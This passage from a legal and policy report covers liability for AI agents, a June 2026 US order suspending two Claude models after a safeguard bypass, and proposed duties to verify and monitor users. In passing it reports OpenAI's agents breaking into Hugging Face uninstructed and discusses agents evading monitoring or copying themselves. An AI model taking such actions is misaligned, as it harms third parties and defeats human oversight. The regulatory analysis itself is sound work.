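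OpenAI's terms for Dots are less clear. They make users responsible for the actions Dots take "on your behalf". If an instruction hidden in a web page makes a Dot send the user's files to a thief, the user can plausibly argue that the Dot was acting on the thief's behalf. OpenAI could answer that the user agreed to supervise the Dot. No published ruling in the cases above settles the question.

The firm might also blame the model. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to, which shows that such behaviour can come from the model rather than the customer. OpenAI disclaims most warranties but promises business customers that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that an agent would ask before buying something, and the agent bought something without asking, the customer would have a reasonable counterclaim,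 though the liability cap would normally limit that claim too.

Whether the act was foreseeable has more effect on how much the firm owes. An unexpected break-in is unlikely to count as wilful misconduct, so the cap would probably protect a careful firm from OpenAI's own claim for damages. But the cap would not limit the indemnity, so if the supplier sued OpenAI and won, the firm could owe the full amount even though it never intended the break-in.

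### Consumer law in the EU and UK

Individuals in Europe have protections that business customers mostly lack. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a very similar test. These laws could help someone who subscribes to a personal agent, but not the recruitment firm.

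*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 2025. Two people coded each service's documents against 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve disagreements. All six companies disclaimed any assurance about quality, and none clearly defined the features customers were getting. All six gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice.

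A provider can restrict an agent without changing its terms, for example by cutting a quota. Under EU law on digital services, a provider can generally change a service beyond what keeps it up to standard only if the contract gives a valid reason. The provider must also give consumers clear notice and let them leave free of charge if the change causes more than minor harm. A European subscriber who had bought Claude mainly to run OpenClaw might have had an argument under these rules when Anthropic stopped covering it in April 2026. A likely remedy would have been to end the contract and recover some of the fee, not to make Anthropic restore the service.

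Pandit and colleagues also object that the terms make users solely responsible for outputs without giving them enough information about the model or control over it. They conclude that the terms are potentially unfair, a claim that regulators and courts would have to test. The argument seems strongest where a provider tries to make a consumer pay for an agent's unpredictable act. It is weak against a ban on fraud, since a consumer has no legitimate interest in committing fraud.

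### Remedies for each kind of term

The likely outcomes differ by term. Except where the table mentions a website, the claimant is the model provider.

| Term | Likely remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A person must review high-stakes decisions | Suspension or termination | Proving that nobody reviewed them, and showing a loss |
| No hacking or fraud | Termination, and an indemnity if victims sue the provider | Finding a customer who can pay |
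| No training of competing models on outputs | Termination, possibly an injunction | Copyright preemption, and third parties who never agreed |
| No fake accounts or unauthorised resale | Termination, an injunction and perhaps damages | Identifying the people responsible and enforcing an order abroad |
| No return after a ban | An injunction, possibly under the CFAA | Proving who is behind the new account |
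| The user answers for whatever the agent does | Indemnity from a business; little from a consumer | Unfair-terms law, and doubt about whose behalf the agent acted on |
| A website's ban on AI agents | Blocking the agent, or a contract claim against its user | Recognising the agent, and the cost of suing individual shoppers |

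## Carrying out a government order to cut off users: the June 2026 case

Providers usually write their own access rules and choose when to enforce them. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

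| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of powerful models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires the licence, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
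| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available to the public again |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. It covered foreign nationals both inside the US and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened prosecution.

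The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered the finding minor because other companies' models and its own older ones could produce the same results. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

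### Why Anthropic could not check nationality

Anthropic could have blocked users by location, but that would not have satisfied the order. If, for example, 50 million people in the US used Fable 5 and 4% of them were foreign nationals, blocking every foreign internet address would have left 2 million people with prohibited access and cut off Americans travelling abroad.

Anthropic had checked the identity documents of only some users, and those documents would not have established who counted as a foreign national. US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a French passport does not show whether its holder counts as one. A US driving licence does not normally prove citizenship.

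Business accounts are harder still, because Anthropic deals with the company and may never learn who its employees are. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such an order can also reach internal tools and autonomous agents that foreign staff use indirectly. For example, an American firm's agent might run unattended overnight on Fable 5 and produce a report that a Canadian engineer reads in the morning. The agent's requests might not reveal who will read the report.

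With several weeks, Anthropic could have verified individuals' documents and asked businesses to certify that only permitted staff had access. That might have worked for a bank's security team, but it would have worked badly for a company whose app passes questions from millions of strangers to Claude.

### The legal grounds

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one so broadly.

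Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. The export regulations allow Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

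Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But Commerce used a provision about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals worldwide. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

The larger novelty was to treat use of a model as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the US is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never receives the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or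 source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked those powers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond. Commerce's best argument is probably that distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing, lets a rival obtain some of the technology without the weights. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

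The analogy is good, but distillation may be easier than reconstructing a large program. Even if distillation counts as an export, that would justify restricting people who collect answers in bulk, not a Canadian programmer who asks for help with a few files. The order was easier to justify for any of Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly, because that probably does count as a release, according to the essay.

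Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process in the 2018 act and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

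Legion LegalTech, an American company based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington, DC, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction to suspend the order in the meantime.

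Legion LegalTech argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company did not sue Anthropic, which it described as merely following an order.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and there is no public report of a ruling. A court could well dismiss the case as moot, though Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again. Unless a court rules on the merits, whether remote access is an export remains unsettled.

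### How access returned

Lutnick made his first concession on 26 June, when he replaced the nationality rule with a list of approved organisations. Organisations named in an annex could use Mythos 5, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic could carry out this rule easily because it only had to know which organisation an account belonged to.

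To redeploy Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Anthropic would more often reroute an agent writing software to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the old safeguards were hardly weak enough to justify a worldwide shutdown, although CAISI may have reached this view only after the order.

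Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials can test models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and their safeguards, before broad release.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- **Joint research.** It will provide dedicated staff and computing power.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and competitors on voluntary security tests for the whole industry.

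Separately, Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. One criterion is how much a bypass lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on this criterion, since weaker models could do the same. If the government had agreed to such a scale beforehand, ordering a shutdown over that finding would have been harder.

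In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick again reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and offered no hearing or appeal.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

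*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued against making such a process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

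CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It could apply the government's restriction because nobody outside the company depended on GPT-5.6 yet. Admitting 20 organisations to a new model is much easier than removing one class of people from a model already open to the public.

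### Whether this was licensing

The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

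*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to restrict its own launch, presumably with Anthropic's case in mind. The think tank also objects that the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it, so a president could favour one company, or give one political party's committee early access to a model, without the public knowing.

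The administration denies all this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official on OpenAI's release: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies decide when and how widely to release their models, that tests and meetings are voluntary, and that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

The order's wording supports each side less than that side claims. It states that its section on powerful models does not authorise a mandatory licence. That does not stop Commerce from requiring one under a different law, as Lutnick did, so the export controls did not strictly contradict the order. The wording also does not prove that companies are free to release what they like.

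"De facto" is too weak a term for Anthropic's case, since Lutnick's letter expressly required a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, which suggests that fear was not its only motive. But Sam Altman called the restricted launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open one. OpenAI gave up that plan two weeks after its rival's shutdown, so it was probably under some pressure, even if no official threatened it.

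Security and politics are also hard to separate here. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that people will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its argument rests on the lack of public rules and is persuasive on that point.

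### Precision, speed and cost

The government tried four ways of restricting access within a month, directly or through the companies, and they required very different information:

| Restriction | What the provider had to know | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign nationals (both Claude models) | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Every user |
| Approved organisations only (Mythos 5) | Which organisation an account belongs to | Everyone off the list |
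| Approved partners before launch (GPT-5.6) | The same | Everyone off the list, for 13 days |
| A stricter classifier (Fable 5) | What each request asks for | Users whose harmless requests it blocks |

The classifier best addresses the government's stated worry. If a bypass makes a model dangerous, an American criminal can misuse it as well as a foreign one can, and the classifier applies to both. If Anthropic had been able to apply the nationality rule as written, the American criminal would have kept access.

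Anthropic could switch the models off the same day, but Fable 5 took 19 days to return. Even the first approved list for Mythos 5 took two weeks. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to be restored separately, so some business customers probably waited longer.

Much of the harm fell on customers. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts give credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but neither remedy covers an 18-day suspension. Opus 4.8 remained available, so a firm whose software could switch models automatically might have lost only some quality. An agent without a fallback would have stopped at whatever step it had reached. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that could call the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model.

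The security benefit is doubtful. Other models reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests, and foreign attackers could still use them. One of these models, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company. The shutdown did remove any danger from undiscovered bypasses, but it also took the models away from defenders. To apply the order precisely at 90 minutes' notice, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship or residence status in advance, including those of people who reached Claude through another company's product.

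## Writing a legal duty to restrict and verify use

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to separate its users by nationality, though Anthropic did not know most users' nationalities. A legislature could instead give providers a year's notice of a duty they can carry out. It could require them, in order from the weakest duty to the strongest, to publish their usage policies, follow them, monitor customers and report misuse, verify users, restrict named capabilities to approved users, or block named autonomous uses for everyone.

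Most laws governing model providers are at the weak end of this scale. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. China and the EU go further on some points.

| Duty | Nearest law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in the other two |
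| Follow the rules | The same laws, for safety frameworks instead of usage policies | As above, but from 2028 in Illinois |
| Monitor and report | The same laws, for the gravest incidents; China's 2023 rules on generative AI | State laws as in the first row; China's in force |
| Verify users | China's real-name rules; the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill on chatbots | In force in China; US bill introduced in October 2025 |
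| Restrict capabilities to approved users | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as one option | Voluntary |
| Block autonomous uses | EU data-protection law, for some decisions about people | In force since 2018, mainly for the companies that make the decisions |

### Publishing restrictions and following a framework

California's *SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same clause.

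The clause does little to limit agents. It doesn't require a developer to have any restrictions, so a company that released a model without a usage policy, as xAI did with Grok-1, would have nothing to disclose. Conditions that apply only to approved users, such as those for OpenAI's Daybreak tiers, may not count as "generally applicable". The duty applies only when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model, so a provider that rewrites its usage policy a month later doesn't have to update the report.

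Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have a stronger duty. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition also includes incidents in which a model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

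This duty can turn a voluntary access control into a legal one. Suppose OpenAI's framework promised that the company would verify everyone who gets GPT-6 Cyber. From January, giving the model to an unverified user would break New York law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But no state requires developers to make such a promise. A California Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to keep their frameworks vague. A company can also drop a promise and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons. The duty cannot make the rule on reviewing job rejections legally binding, because an unfair rejection is not a catastrophe.

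California also has few ways of finding out whether a company follows its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois does better by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings. Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this a first for a US state AI law.

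The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would make similar duties national. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also require the largest developers to have a licensed outside organisation judge, at least every six months, whether their frameworks were adequate. A company could pass an Illinois audit by following a weak framework, but it should fail this assessment.

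The bill would also require a developer to publish a new report when it adds a feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving an existing model a computer-use tool could therefore trigger a report, even if the model had not changed.

### Monitoring and reporting

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and, once the newer laws take effect, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

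SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in probably fell outside most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It would have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act would cover the break-in more clearly because it counts any loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured.

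None of the three state laws expressly requires a provider to monitor its customers. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A provider that keeps fewer records will learn less and have less to report. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require more. A provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must respond, for example by warning the customer or suspending the service, and must keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

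The state laws do cover developers' own internal use of frontier models, which terms of service do not. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also deal with models that circumvent oversight.

Two other bills in Congress concern what developers tell the government. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes one that would leave the reporting thresholds to the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner introduced the other, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), on 21 July. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that Warner's bill would require providers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before releasing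 it. Providers would not need the agency's approval or have to fix any problems it found.

A provider that refused could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the agency's guidance. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that minimum is about 7% of daily revenue. The law firm's summary mentions no duty to check who the model's customers are.

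### Verifying users by law

China has required identity checks since January 2023 for services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Providers must confirm users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. The check is easy to carry out because Chinese phone companies already identify their subscribers. The authorities can use it to find out who opened an account, but they learn little about what an agent does with that account.

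As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the GUARD Act would make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Existing users would lose access until they passed. The bill aims to keep children away from AI companions, and identity documents suit that aim because they show the holder's age. But they don't show whether the holder plans to use an agent for fraud, so a fraudster with a valid passport would keep access. If a similar law covered 100 million people and the checks wrongly failed 1% of them, a million people would lose access.

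Other US proposals concern computing power instead of models:

- **SB 1047.** An earlier California bill would have made operators of computer clusters carry out know-your-customer checks and be able to shut down a customer's training run, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- **The cloud rule.** In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report when such customers train certain large models. A company would first have to find out which customers were foreign.
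- **The Remote Access Security Act.** This bill would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to technology that already falls under export rules, mainly advanced chips. The House passed it in January 2026. If Congress enacted it, an order like the one in June might have a firmer legal basis.

### Restricting capabilities and autonomous uses

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any US state law.

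A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Its safety chapter lists staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users at first, as one example of a safeguard. It also lists filtering outputs and training a model to refuse requests, so a developer may choose those instead if they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

European law already restricts some autonomous uses of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If a recruitment firm in Paris lets its AI agent reject applicants without human review, it may break this rule even if its contract with OpenAI allows the practice. The duty falls mainly on the firm, which is sensible because the firm knows whether a manager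 read the applications and OpenAI does not. Legislators who want humans to make certain decisions should usually regulate the organisations responsible for those decisions.

American bills that would let the government stop a model's release have made little progress. AGORA (2024) lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as defunct. The bill would have created a review office and banned the deployment of risky models. Senate negotiators returned to the idea in September 2026 with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

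That draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft from June would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, and any bill Congress has not passed by January 2027 will lapse. For now the state laws are the only ones of their kind in the US, though DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge them.

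### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

The most developed plan for verification comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that companies renting out AI chips should identify anyone who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. The cloud company would:

1. Confirm the customer's registration, directors and owners against government records.
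2. Ask what the computing power is for.
3. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run models but seems to be training one.
4. Report customers that match a high-risk profile to the government, and refuse those that the rules exclude.

This duty is modeled on banking rules, which also show what can go wrong. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers then split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made such splitting a crime. Financial companies in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

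Egan and Heim expected their own scheme to be much cheaper because it would affect only a handful of customers. They excluded the computing power used to run models. If legislators applied the scheme to agents, where one customer may send millions of small requests, it would lose most of its advantages.

The threshold would be the first problem. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Suppose it has 100 billion active parameters and the scheme applies to customers who use 10²⁶ operations. A customer would reach the threshold after

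10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

An agent that works nonstop and uses 288 million tokens a day would need about 4,750 years to reach the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that agent would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses, and still miss a fraudster whose emails use few tokens.

Splitting the work would also be easier than training a model in small pieces, which poses hard engineering problems. Independent requests can simply be divided between accounts. The Moonshot traffic that Anthropic detected averaged fewer than six requests per account per day.

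The cost of each check would also matter more. A $100 check is trivial for a customer spending $50 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4, but it equals five months' fees on a $20 monthly subscription. The provider would learn less from the check, too. Cloud companies can often tell training from other work by the chips a customer orders and how they connect, without reading the customer's data, but an AI provider has to read an email to tell whether it is fraudulent.

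Egan and Heim foresaw that an AI agent might try to rent its own computing power, for instance to make copies of itself, so they wanted compute providers to confirm that every customer is a real legal entity. Model providers could do the same for business accounts, but this check would not stop an agent from misusing its owner's verified account.

### A sample duty

Because quantity is such a poor guide to danger, a legal duty for agents should depend on what they can do. It might read like this:

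1. **Trigger.** The duty applies to any company that gives others access to a listed capability, including a company that resells or hosts somebody else's model.
2. **Threshold.** The regulator lists a capability if published tests show that an agent with it could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network, without a person choosing each step. A listing lapses after six months unless the regulator renews it.
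3. **Standard of care.** The company must take reasonable steps to establish who the customer is, what the capability is for and who can stop the agent. It must also look for misuse across linked accounts and act on what it finds.
4. **Evidence.** The company must record approvals, refusals, appeals and suspensions. An independent auditor must test the controls every year, including with simulated attacks.
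5. **Internal use.** The company must apply equivalent controls to its own agents.
6. **Small firms.** A company may rely on a check that an approved verifier or another covered company made in the past year.
7. **Open-weight models.** A developer must test a model for listed capabilities before publishing it, including after removing its refusals. If it finds one, it must give the regulator 60 days' notice.

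The trigger is wider than in New York, where companies that only host or build on other developers' models have no duties, according to DWT. The threshold, like the one in Warner's bill, defines covered models by what they can do.

The phrase "reasonable steps" is vague, but courts have long experience with it. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Suppose checks cost $300 each and 2,000 organisations apply in a year, so the checks cost $600,000 in total. If they cut the yearly chance of a $200 million attack from 2% to 1%, they prevent an expected loss of $2 million, so a company that skipped them would be careless.

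The FRONTIER Act's standard is weaker in one respect. A model passes if its total expected benefits outweigh its total catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass without the $600,000 checks.

Applied to cases from earlier sections, the sample duty would work like this:

| Case | Effect of the sample duty |
|---|---|
| Office-supplies agent | None, however long it runs |
| Agent that rejects job applicants | None; employment and data-protection law apply to the firm |
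| Independent penetration tester | One check, which other providers may accept |
| Reseller with 20,000 fake accounts | The reseller breaks the law, and the provider must look for links between the accounts |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI must monitor them together and name someone who can stop them |
| A published open-weight model with a listed capability | None for someone who runs it privately |

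The draft handles the first three cases well. It would also have given OpenAI a legal reason to act on its security tool's warning two weeks before the attack. It is weaker against the reseller, which may be in a country that ignores the law, so stopping it would depend on the provider's monitoring.

The last case is the hardest. If the law banned publishing such models, defenders like Hugging Face's staff would lose a useful tool, and Chinese developers could still publish theirs. If the law did not cover these models, it would burden hosted models while anyone could download an equivalent. Sixty days' notice is a compromise that gives defenders time to prepare.

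The six-month limit also helps. It roughly matches the lag Epoch AI measured for hacking, so the regulator would have to reconsider each listing at about the time an equivalent model became available for download. The regulator might still renew some listings to hinder unskilled abusers.

### Privacy and free speech

Any duty to verify creates records that somebody can steal. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A law could reduce this risk by making verifiers delete documents after a check and pass on only the result. The sample duty would also affect thousands of organisations instead of hundreds of millions of people. Monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy. Systems that leave the text with the customer, like those OpenAI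 and Anthropic are building, would help.

Identity checks also make it harder to speak and read anonymously, which the US Constitution protects to some extent. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages, but the Court relied on the state's power to keep such material from children. Adults have a right to ask a model about politics, so a law that required identification from all users would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. A rule limited to agents that can break into networks would be easier to defend, because it would mostly regulate conduct and let people use ordinary models without identifying themselves.

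Even a duty to publish may violate the First Amendment. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. SB 53's clause on use restrictions is safer because it does not require developers to take a position on controversial speech.

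### Competition and obsolescence

A mandate could protect large companies from competition, because they can afford verification teams and auditors more easily than small ones. Legislators usually respond by exempting firms below a certain size, but size is a poor measure of danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as "large" only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a hacking model but had not yet sold anything would not count as large.

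The sample duty therefore keeps the same checks for everyone and lets small firms share the cost. Firms would need some legal protection to do this because, as Egan and Heim point out, US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers.

The remaining objection is that the technology changes faster than legislation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that this pace makes mandatory transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more even-handed, warning that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and that waiting may leave society exposed. It supports SB 53 because the law produces evidence for later laws, but does not want legislation to end there.

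OpenAI and Anthropic both reorganised their cybersecurity programmes within months of launching them, so a law that described the old tiers would already be out of date. This is a good argument against writing the details of access tiers into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring verification at all, since the reason for knowing who controls a dangerous agent does not depend on the current model. A statute could set the general duty and leave the list of capabilities to a regulator.

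King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body could probably update the list faster than a government department, but its largest members would benefit from rules that were expensive for smaller rivals. A safer arrangement would let the industry propose technical tests but leave listing decisions to a public regulator, which would have to publish its reasons each time it renewed a listing.

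## Judging whether private rules on autonomous use are legitimate

A public regulator that restricted what agents could do would have to give reasons, and the companies affected could usually challenge the restrictions in court. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict agents, mostly without having to give reasons or face such challenges. Their rules may still be good. Few people would object to a ban on rejecting job applicants without human review, but some might ask why a software company gets to impose it.

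### Six criteria

Scholars faced a similar problem when social networks began deciding what billions of people could post. In 2018 the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor proposed judging platforms by the values of the rule of law, such as whether they publish their rules, keep them reasonably stable, apply them equally and enforce them fairly. He read the terms of 14 platforms and found that they did poorly by these standards. The same year, campaigners and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should release enforcement figures, explain their actions to users, and offer an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

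Private regulation in other industries often includes outside review. FINRA, the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves, writes its own rules, but a government agency must approve most of them and hears appeals from brokers whom FINRA has penalised.

These ideas suggest six criteria. Suppose a provider closes the small firm's account because of something its office-supplies agent did. The owner would want to know:

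1. **Published text.** Was the rule available to read beforehand?
2. **Stable wording.** Was it the same rule when the firm built the agent?
3. **Stated reasons.** Why does the rule exist, and how did the agent break it?
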